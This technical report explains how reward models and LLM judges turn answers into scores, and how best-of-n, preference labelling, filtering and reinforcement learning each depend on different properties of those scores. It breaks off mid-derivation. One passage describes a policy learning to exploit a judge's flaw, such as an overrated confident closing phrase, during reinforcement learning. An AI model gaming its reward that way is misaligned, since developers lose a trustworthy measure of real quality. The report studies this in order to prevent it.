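# How the Use Made of a Reward Model or LLM Judge Determines Which of Its Properties Matter

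## Judges, scores and the four uses

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a number representing the answer's quality. A large language model (LLM) prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers can do the same job, and is then called an LLM judge. This report uses *judge* for both. The language model that writes the answers is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. *True quality* is what the developer cares about, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a reply helps the person who asked. Measuring it directly is usually slow or expensive, so experiments use a stronger "gold" judge, human labels or checked correctness instead.

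Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sort the applications of judges by stage: choosing among answers when a model is in use, preparing training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Preparing data covers two different jobs, labelling pairs of answers and filtering single ones, so there are four uses in all. One judge can serve all four with the same scores, but it may not serve them equally well.

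### How a trained reward model produces a score

Most reward models start out as language models. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small layer that outputs a single number after the model has read the whole answer. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person or another model preferred.

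Pairs contain no scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, then

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

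Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and so do 102 and 101. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and equivalent functions imply identical preference probabilities. Preference data therefore can't determine where zero lies on a given prompt. A score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 3 on a calculus problem don't necessarily represent the same quality. Some developers shift the scores to average zero on each prompt, but that is only a convention, because a typical answer then gets zero whether typical answers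 to that prompt are excellent or dreadful.

Other kinds of training data do fix the zero point. If each answer is labeled correct or incorrect, the developer can train the judge to output the probability that an answer is correct, so a score of 0.8 has a meaning without comparison to another answer. A *process reward model* applies the same idea to each step of a solution.

### How a language model judge produces a score

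An LLM judge outputs text, and the developer has to get a number from it. The simplest way is pointwise scoring, where the developer prompts the judge to rate each answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, independently of the other answers.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. The prompt asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or C, with C for a tie. Because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, careful users ask twice, once in each order. A verdict on a pair doesn't give either answer a score. Ranking a pool by comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for 4 answers and 120 for 16.

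With a rubric, the judge checks an answer against a list of explicit criteria and the developer adds up the results, so an answer that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.7. People may write the criteria, or a model may generate them for each prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that if the rubric omits an important requirement, the total can mislead even when every judgment is sound.

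Before an LLM judge outputs a rating, it computes a probability for every rating it could give, and these probabilities contain more information than the rating alone. Suppose it puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for one answer, and 60% on a 7 and 40% on a 6 for another. The most probable rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared using the most probable rating with using the average across several judges and prompt formats, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They also found that asking for written reasoning first narrows the distribution. For GPT-4o's pointwise ratings on one benchmark, the standard deviation was 0.103 of the scale without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

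### What each use does with the score

In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns only the highest-scoring answer. The process does not change the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

A judge that labels preference pairs does the job of a human annotator. It compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer then trains the policy on these labels using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues that makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In the standard form of DPO, all the labelling is done before training begins. According to Lambert, models rather than people supply the labels in most of the popular datasets for this kind of training.

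In filtering, the judge scores a large set of answers, often the policy's own, and the developer keeps the best answer to each prompt or every answer above a cutoff. The policy then learns to imitate the kept answers through ordinary supervised training, which changes its weights. Unless the developer adds weighting by score, an answer that was barely kept counts as much in training as the best one in the set.

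Online reinforcement learning uses the judge throughout training. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the judge scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then makes answers that scored above a baseline more probable and the others less so. The updated policy answers the next batch. A penalty usually discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting point. The result is a policy with new weights, which depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

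### One decision, or thousands of updates

In best-of-n, the judge picks one answer from a fixed pool. A bad pick affects only that answer, because the policy that generates the next pool doesn't change. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studies only this case, not repeated optimization.

Reinforcement learning uses the same judge throughout a run, which Lambert puts at thousands or even millions of batches, with a policy update between each. Suppose a judge overrates answers with a certain confident closing phrase, and the policy uses that phrase in 1% of its answers. In best-of-n, a pool of four contains such an answer about 4% of the time, so the flaw seldom matters. In reinforcement learning, each appearance of the phrase earns a high reward, so the update makes the phrase more common in the next batch. The policy also starts to write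 answers unlike any in the judge's training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as forcing the reward model to extrapolate where it had been interpolating.

DPO and filtering fall in between. Training takes many steps, but the judge labels or selects answers only once, so the policy cannot search for new answers that the judge overrates.

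### Pairwise accuracy and what it discards

Benchmarks mostly rate judges by *pairwise accuracy*. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) defines this as the share of answer pairs for which the judge's ranking matches the ranking by true quality. This definition counts a tied score as an error unless the answers are equally good, while Wang and colleagues give a tie half a point.

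A small example shows how much the figure can leave out. Landesberg imagines a prompt with four candidate answers, A, B, C and D, whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The table below shows scores from four hypothetical judges. The *tie rate* is the share of pairs with identical scores. *Reward variance* is the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the policy is likely to give to one prompt. The table treats the four answers as equally likely and gives half a point for ties.

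| Judge | Scores for A, B, C, D | Pairwise accuracy | True quality of the pick | Tie rate | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the top two | 7, 8, 5, 3 | 83% | 0.70 | 0% | 3.69 |
| Swaps the bottom two | 8, 7, 3, 5 | 83% | 0.90 | 0% | 3.69 |
| Right order, tiny gaps | 5.02, 5.01, 5.00, 4.99 | 100% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.0001 |
| Everything tied | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 50% | 0.74 on average | 100% | 0 |

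Pairwise accuracy ignores where in the ranking an error falls. Two of these judges order five of the six pairs correctly, but one picks the best answer and the other picks one worse than the average random pick (0.74). *Top-1 accuracy*, the share of prompts on which the judge's highest-scored candidate is the best one, separates them. On this prompt, the judge that swaps the bottom two scores 100%, the one that swaps the top two scores 0%, and the one that ties everything scores 25%, the same as random choice. *Recovery* is the judge's gain over random choice divided by the gain from perfect selection. It is 100% for the judge that swaps the bottom two and about −27% for the one that swaps the top two.

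Some benchmarks already measure top-1 accuracy but simply call it accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether the judge can pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the score differences. The judge with tiny gaps has perfect accuracy but almost no reward variance. Razin and colleagues show that reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy, so it measures how far apart the judge scores them. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparisons between judges require a common scale. Reward variance is different from the variance of gradient estimates, a more familiar quantity in reinforcement learning. One part of RewardBench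 2 does measure gaps, using questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

The source of the answers in a benchmark also matters. RewardBench 2 draws on 20 different models, along with some human-written text. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores only *on-policy* answers, which come from the policy being trained, and these may be far more alike than answers from 20 models. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on *off-policy* answers, which come from elsewhere, can mislead for this reason.

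### Ranking within a prompt, ties and calibration

Some evaluations report the correlation between judge scores and true quality over a whole dataset. This correlation can be high even when the judge is bad at *within-prompt ranking*, which means putting different answers to the same prompt in the right order. Suppose an easy prompt has two answers of quality 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has two of quality 0.3 and 0.2. A judge that scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets both pairs backwards, but the overall correlation is still 0.95 because the judge scores the answers to the easy prompt higher than the answers to the hard one. On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 overall for a GPT-5 judge and 0.27 within prompts.

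That judge could rate answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and its tie rate was 67%. Wang and colleagues measured lower rates on a nine-point scale, 17% for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, when they took the most probable rating as the score. Tie rates also depend on the answers, since similar answers are more likely to get the same rating.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated judge gives its favoured answer an 80% chance of being better in each of 100 pairs, that answer is better in about 80 of them. A judge can order every pair correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance by giving 55% each time. Wang and colleagues measure calibration with squared error. Suppose people prefer answer A 70% of the time. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an expected squared error of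 0.21, while one that gives it 1.0 has 0.30, although both favour A. A score scale can also be poorly calibrated across prompts, as when an 8 stands for good work on one prompt and mediocre work on another.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the literature that a judge's discriminative accuracy may not match how well it performs in use. Razin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that in reinforcement learning a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one. These results raise the question of which property of the scores each use depends on, and why a judge that is good at picking the best candidate can still be bad for training a model.

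## What each use reads from the same scores

One can find out what a use depends on by changing the scores and checking whether the outcome changes. If adding 5 to every score on a prompt doesn't change the outcome, a judge that scores every response to that prompt 5 points too high does no harm in that use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) applies this idea to reward functions in general: whatever one derives from a reward function determines the function only up to some set of transformations.

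This section needs only three kinds of change to the scores. A *shift* adds a constant to every score on a prompt. A *rescaling* multiplies every score on a prompt by a positive constant. A *change of shape* applies some other strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, which keeps the answers in the same order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. The constant or function can differ from prompt to prompt.

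### The algebra, use by use

If f is strictly increasing, then f(r₁) > f(r₂) exactly when r₁ > r₂, so best-of-n picks the same answer after any of the three changes. A hard label depends on the same comparison, so it doesn't change either. Both can change if f isn't strictly increasing. Rounding, for example, never reverses a pair, but it can turn two different scores into a tie.

A *soft label* gives the probability that one answer beats another, usually computed from their scores r₁ and r₂ with the Bradley-Terry formula σ(r₁ − r₂). Adding the same constant to both scores therefore has no effect, but tripling them turns a 73% label into a 95% one.

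Filtering with one cutoff for the whole dataset keeps an answer if r ≥ c, and any of the three changes can move an answer across the cutoff. If the same change applies to every prompt, the developer can undo it by moving the cutoff. If the change differs between prompts, no single cutoff can undo it. Landesberg splits each score into the prompt's average and the answer's deviation from it, and only the deviation matters in best-of-n. For the GPT-5 judge in that study, 74% of the variance in scores lay between prompts, and a global filter depends heavily on that variance.

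Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO change an answer's probability according to its *advantage*, the score minus a baseline. If the baseline is the average score on the prompt, adding a constant c to all of the prompt's scores again has no effect: (r + c) − (r̄ + c) = r − r̄. Multiplying the scores by λ multiplies every advantage by λ. Some methods instead use the average of the other sampled answers' scores as the baseline, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this changes the advantages only by a constant factor.

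The penalty for drifting from the starting policy gives scale a second role. Rafailov and colleagues derive the policy that is optimal under such a penalty. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(answer) · exp(r / β),

where π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. A shift multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

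GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group of answers, so λ cancels too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training a model to recommend films and books. Suppose one answer in a group of eight scores 0.025, because one of 40 people suggested the same title, and the other seven score 0. The advantages are 2.47 and −0.35. They would be the same if all 40 people had suggested the title and the answer had scored 1.

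| Use | Shift on a prompt | Rescaling on a prompt | Change of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hard labels | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Filter: best answer to each prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Soft labels from score differences | No effect | Matters | Matters |
| Policy gradient with a baseline | No effect | Matters | Matters |
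| GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation | No effect | No effect | Matters |
| Filter: one cutoff for all prompts | Matters | Matters | Matters |

Some versions of GRPO divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch of prompts. This removes a rescaling of the scores that is common to all prompts but not one that affects only some of them, so in the table these versions belong with a plain policy gradient.

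The last column matters in practice. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would barely notice the difference, but with raw Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. If the developer subtracts the reference answer's score and then applies log σ before training, the factor is 1.01. This transformation is strictly increasing, so it would not change any best-of-n choice or hard label. In their experiments, it produced better policies than the raw scores at the same distance from the starting policy.

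The subtraction has to come before any nonlinear function. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't by itself change the policy gradient, but it changes where the scores fall on the function's curve. Preference data don't determine that constant, which is why Wang, Nagpal and colleagues subtracted a reference score for each prompt. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on that prompt.

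### Three judges on one prompt

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and their true qualities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Judge A ranks them correctly but with tiny gaps between scores. Judge B spreads its scores widely but swaps the top two answers. Judge C only separates good answers from bad ones. The best-of-4 pool contains each answer once, and ties are broken at random.

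| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| True quality of the best-of-4 pick | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 on average |
| Hard labels on the six pairs | 6 right | 5 right, 1 wrong | 4 right, 2 ties |
| Soft label, best answer against worst | 51% | 67% | 73% |
| Answers kept by a filter at 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average true quality of kept answers | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
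| First-order gain from a policy gradient | 0.0007 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Same, after dividing by the standard deviation | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Judge A is the best of the three for picking an answer, and no judge could do better. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n. The same scores are useless for a filter with a cutoff of 0.5, because every answer passes, but a cutoff of 0.715 would keep only the two best. As soft labels, the scores barely favor better answers, giving only a 51% preference for an answer of quality 0.9 over one of quality 0.2. Multiplying A's scores by 100 would raise that label to 95%.

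### How much one training step gains

The last two rows of the table come from a simplified model of training. A *tabular softmax policy* has a separate adjustable number θᵢ, called a logit, for each answer, and gives that answer the probability

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ).

If r̄ is the average score under these probabilities, the derivative of r̄ with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). A training step of size η therefore changes θᵢ by η pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Average true quality q̄ responds to the logits in the same way, with derivative pᵢ(qᵢ − q̄). Multiplying the two and adding up over the answers gives the first-order gain in true quality:

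Δq̄ ≈ η Σᵢ pᵢ² (qᵢ − q̄)(rᵢ − r̄).

The drift penalty has no effect on the first step, because the policy hasn't moved yet. For judge A, the average true quality is 0.525 and the average score is 0.715, so with η = 1 the gain is

(1/16) × [(−0.325)(−0.015) + (−0.125)(−0.005) + (0.075)(0.005) + (0.375)(0.015)] ≈ 0.0007.

The same calculation gives 0.018 for B and 0.028 for C. One step with B therefore improves the policy about 25 times as much as one step with A, even though B ranks the wrong answer first. Scores exactly equal to true quality would give 0.017, slightly less than B.

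With n equally likely answers, the formula becomes

Δq̄ ≈ (η/n) × (correlation of r with q) × (standard deviation of q) × (standard deviation of r).

A's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true quality, compared with 0.86 for B and 0.87 for C. But A's standard deviation is only 0.011, compared with 0.32 for B and 0.5 for C, which makes A slow. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor, so only correlation separates the judges. A is then slightly ahead, at 0.064 against 0.056.

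Another way to remove the scale is to replace each score with its quantile, the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that these quantiles stay the same under any strictly increasing change to the scores, so a policy gradient that uses them depends only on how the scores order the answers. Judge A's scores become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and its gain rises to 0.018, the same as Judge B's with raw scores.

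### After the first step

The formula covers only the start of training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, a tabular policy eventually converges to one that maximizes the reward. Without a drift penalty, training would end at a true quality of 0.9 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.75 with C, the same as the best-of-4 results. B ends lowest despite its fast start. With B, true quality rises above 0.6 while the third and fourth answers both gain probability, then falls back toward 0.6 as the third takes over.

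A developer may never reach that end point with A. Without a penalty, compressing the scores a hundredfold only makes small-step training take a hundred times as long. With a penalty, it also limits how far the policy can go. If β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a true quality of 0.55 with A, 0.68 with B and 0.75 with C. Training with A barely improves on the starting quality of 0.525, however long it lasts. Multiplying A's scores by 100 raises the optimal policy's true quality to 0.90.

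Common training tools correct for scale only in part. Li and colleagues note that Adam, a widely used optimizer, compensates for a rescaling common to all prompts, though the rescaling still changes the balance between the reward and the drift penalty. Adam can't correct compression that affects only some prompts. Razin and colleagues created this fault for their experiments by multiplying the gold judge's scores by 0.001 on half the training prompts, which left every ranking intact. They then normalized the scores with a single mean and standard deviation from 5,000 answers, but scores on the compressed prompts still varied far less than those on the rest.

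A real language model also differs from a tabular policy because its answers share parameters, so raising the probability of one answer affects similar ones. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse such a policy and find an extra term for the overlap between answers. They also show that the effect of a scoring error depends on how probable the answer is. If only very improbable answers have wrong scores, the trained policy stays close to the one that correct scores would have produced, at least for a limited training time. This is because the factor pᵢ² gives an answer with a probability of 1% a weight of only 0.0001. Best-of-n gives no such protection, since a pool of 100 contains that answer 63% of the time and will select it if the judge overrates it enough.

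### Compressed scores and noisy scores

Now suppose every score also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is twice the gap between A's neighbouring scores but small compared with the gaps in B's and C's scores.

The best-of-4 pick with A falls from 0.90 to about 0.70 on average, because A now picks the best answer only 52% of the time. That is below C, which stays at 0.75, but above B at 0.60. A's hard labels degrade more, with pairwise accuracy dropping from 100% to about 72%, while B's stays at roughly 83%.

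Dividing by the standard deviation no longer helps, because much of the spread in A's scores is now error. The normalized gain for A falls from 0.064 to about 0.034 on average, while B and C stay at 0.056. In about 13% of cases the errors reverse the direction of A's update, so the step lowers true quality. Without the division, such a step would be tiny. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. When the differences within a group are about as small as the noise, the normalized advantages are still full size, but the noise determines their signs. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error in the gradient estimate. With everything else equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the spread of the scores quadruples the bound.

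*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests this in real training. It treats each score as true utility plus noise with variance τ², so the variance within a group is roughly the variance of the true utilities plus τ². Dividing by the standard deviation should help when the variance of the true utilities is larger than τ² and hurt when it is smaller. The experiment compared training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using GRPO and a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. These results fit the noise explanation, but the experiment didn't measure τ². Removing the division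 also gives more weight to prompts where the scores vary widely, which could account for some of the improvement.

One reason to keep the division is that, according to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), it makes training more stable by stopping prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the update. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the choice often matters little when rewards are 0 or 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation instead of the batch's raised recall by 0.69 points with their smallest model, and the differences in three other settings were too small to tell from chance. With fractional rewards, one run in which a single person's vote could produce a full-size advantage diverged after about 850 steps, although a similar run on another model was stable once they controlled the length of the answers.

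Exact compression and noisy compression can produce the same narrow band of scores, but exact compression does not affect best-of-n selection, and a developer can correct it for training by rescaling the scores for each prompt. Rescaling does not correct noisy compression, because it enlarges the errors and the signal by the same factor. A judge with noisy compression is also poor at selection, and there is no way to avoid the problem in any row of the invariance table.

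If an LLM judge's ratings vary from run to run, the developer can tell the two apart by having it grade each answer several times. If repeated ratings of one answer differ as much as ratings of different answers, the gaps are mostly noise. Averaging 16 ratings would cut the error in the example from 0.02 to 0.005 and bring A's best-of-4 pick back up to about 0.88. A trained reward model normally returns the same score for the same answer every time, so its errors don't show up as variation and averaging can't remove them. The developer has to compare its within-prompt ranking with human labels or checked correctness, using answers from the policy it will score.

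## Best-of-n reranking: finding the best answer in the pool

Best-of-n uses only the top of a judge's ranking of the answers to a prompt. If two judges rank the same answer first, the user gets the same result however they order the others.

Pairwise accuracy can therefore be very misleading, especially in large pools. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. A judge that ranks the best answer first and the other 15 in reverse order picks the best answer, even though it gets only 15 pairs right (12.5%). A judge that swaps only the top two gets 119 pairs right but picks the second-best answer.

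Razin and colleagues prove that no judge does better at best-of-n reranking than one that orders every pair of answers correctly. In any pool, the answer that such a judge scores highest also has the highest true quality. Since this is true of every pool the policy might produce, no other judge can do better on average. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which is why the guarantee doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

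The middle of the ranking still matters a little, because a mediocre answer can be the best of a weak pool. This happens less often as the pool grows. The best answer is in the top tenth of the policy's outputs 34% of the time in a pool of 4, and 81% of the time in a pool of 16.

### The gain from an imperfect judge

A simple model shows how much a judge's errors cost. Suppose the true quality q of the policy's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, in units of standard deviations from the prompt's average. The judge's score is

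s = ρq + √(1 − ρ²) · z,

where z is an independent standard normal error. The score then has a standard normal distribution too, and its correlation with true quality is ρ. Among answers with a given score s, the average true quality is ρs. The winning score is the largest of n standard normal draws, and if its expected value is mₙ, then

expected true quality of the pick = ρ · mₙ.

mₙ is about 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Random choice gives 0, perfect selection gives mₙ and the judge gives ρmₙ, so recovery is ρmₙ / mₙ = ρ. The pool size cancels, so a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.3 achieves 30% of the possible gain whether it picks from 4 answers or 64.

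A better judge can replace a lot of sampling. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with answer quality, the answer it picks from 3 is on average 0.59 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A judge with a correlation of 0.27 needs more than 40 answers to match that. The absolute gain also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, so even a perfect judge adds little if the policy's answers are all about equally good.

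### Good agreement, poor picks

Landesberg uses this model as a baseline for real judges. The main test has four candidate answers for each of the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Two come from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama-405B. Landesberg compares GPT-5's picks with the dataset's reference scores, which range from 0 to 1.

GPT-5's picks recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, but a developer who checked only the overall correlation of 0.47 would have expected much better picks.

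Differences between prompts explain most of that gap. They account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, leaving 26% and 19% within prompts. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5's scores had been uncorrelated with the reference scores within each prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

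Under the normal model, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 should give 27% recovery, but actual recovery was 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties, along with errors that don't fit the model. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and on about 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice was random. Ties are so common because GPT-5 tends to give answers to the same prompt the same score. Its use of only about 20 distinct scores can't be the whole cause, because 20 evenly used scores would tie only 5% of pairs of unrelated answers. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

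Landesberg also tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, so the normal model predicts recovery fairly well. The overall correlation overestimates recovery by 11 to 23 points, but it puts the five judges in the right order. It may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges on a fixed set of candidates, but it is a poor way to decide whether a judge is worth using.

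Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, as expected from the invariance argument. Landesberg fitted a monotone calibration curve to each judge's scores, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points.

These figures depend on the candidates as well as the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's candidates, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, because avoiding a terrible answer is easy. In ordinary use, all the candidates come from one model and may be more alike than those in the main test. A pilot tested this case with four answers from Llama-3.3-70B, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the reference scores. Recovery was only 2.2%, despite an overall correlation of 0.70, but the pilot covered just 24 prompts, too few for a reliable figure.

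The reference scores are another weak point. In the main test, Landesberg takes them from the dataset as given and describes them as proxies for quality. In the pilot, another language model produced them. A test on 512 mathematics problems avoids this weakness because each answer is either correct or incorrect. The within-prompt correlation there was 0.30 and recovery was 30%, so low recovery isn't limited to subjective scores.

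### Comparing answers directly

If GPT-5 can tell two answers apart but gives both an 85, asking it to compare them should help. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, a best-of-2 task. Switching from separate ratings to direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate, so GPT-5 had access to much of the information missing from its separate ratings. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

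The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with separate ratings and 12.3% when it compared all six pairs, which took 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with ratings and 68.6% with comparisons, which took about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% in the main test that the two settings must differ in some important way. Comparing the two formats within each test is therefore safer than comparing results across tests. An earlier best-of-4 analysis had favored comparisons, with 51.3% recovery against 20.7%, but almost none of its prompts had all six pairs.

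Comparing every pair also takes more comparisons than best-of-n requires. A knockout tournament finds a winner in n − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates an answer. The table gives the number of comparisons for a pool of 16, not counting repeats to correct for position bias.

| Format | Calls to the judge | Answers read in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 16 | 16 |
| Listwise, all answers in one prompt | 1 | 16 |
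| Knockout | 15 | 30 |
| Every pair | 120 | 240 |

The knockout saves calls, but a single misjudged match can eliminate the best answer. In a pool of 16, the best answer has to win four matches in a row, and if it wins each with probability 0.8, it wins the tournament only 41% of the time. Opponents also tend to get better from round to round, which makes the later matches harder to judge. Losing to the second-best answer does little harm, however, so the loss in quality can be much smaller than one would expect from the 41% win rate.

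Listwise judging needs only one call, but that call contains the whole pool. Sixteen long research reports may not fit in the judge's context window, though 16 short replies may fit easily. Correcting for position bias is also harder than in pairwise judging, because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways and a pair in only two.

Repeating the ratings is a way to break ties that takes less compute. On 500 prompts, Landesberg rated every answer five times and averaged the ratings, which reduced the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so when ties were broken, the chosen answer must have been wrong about as often as before. Repeating ratings only for the top two candidates, and only when they were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

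A developer with access to a better but more expensive judge can save it for the prompts where it would help most. Asking the cheaper judge for a 95% confidence interval around each rating identified these prompts better than the gap between the top two scores, which was almost always zero with GPT-5. When Landesberg sent the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals for better scoring, the picks gained 26% of the best possible improvement over choosing prompts at random, compared with 5% when the score gap was used.

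### From one pair to a whole pool

Results on pairs are also a poor guide to larger pools unless one allows for the extra competitors. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of research agents, systems that search for information and write a report, on pairs. Each pair consisted of a recorded agent run and a copy with a single planted flaw. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy, and a tie counted as a failure. Even the best judges succeeded on only 45.7% of flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of flaws in tool use and 47.5% of flaws in the final reports.

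They then placed each original in a pool with four to seven flawed versions of itself, and the original had to outscore all of them. Accuracy fell. The drop was smaller for final reports and largest for the recorded steps of the agent's work, which are long and spread the evidence of a flaw over many places.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. A judge can't rank the original above every flawed version more often than it ranks it above the one with the hardest flaw to spot. If every flaw is equally hard to spot, a judge with independent, normally distributed errors that gets 75% of pairs right would pick the original 48% of the time against four flawed versions and 37% of the time against seven. So the lower accuracy in *Time to REFLECT* doesn't necessarily mean that judges get worse at scoring when the pool is larger. But a developer who plans to pick from eight answers should still test the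 judge on pools of eight.

### What a larger pool selects for

Sampling more answers gives the policy more chances to write a good one. It also gives the judge more chances to overrate a bad one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the balance between these effects with a single curve. Let u be an answer's quantile, meaning the share of the policy's answers to that prompt that score no higher, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that quantile. The highest-scoring of n answers has a quantile with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

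expected true quality of the pick = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

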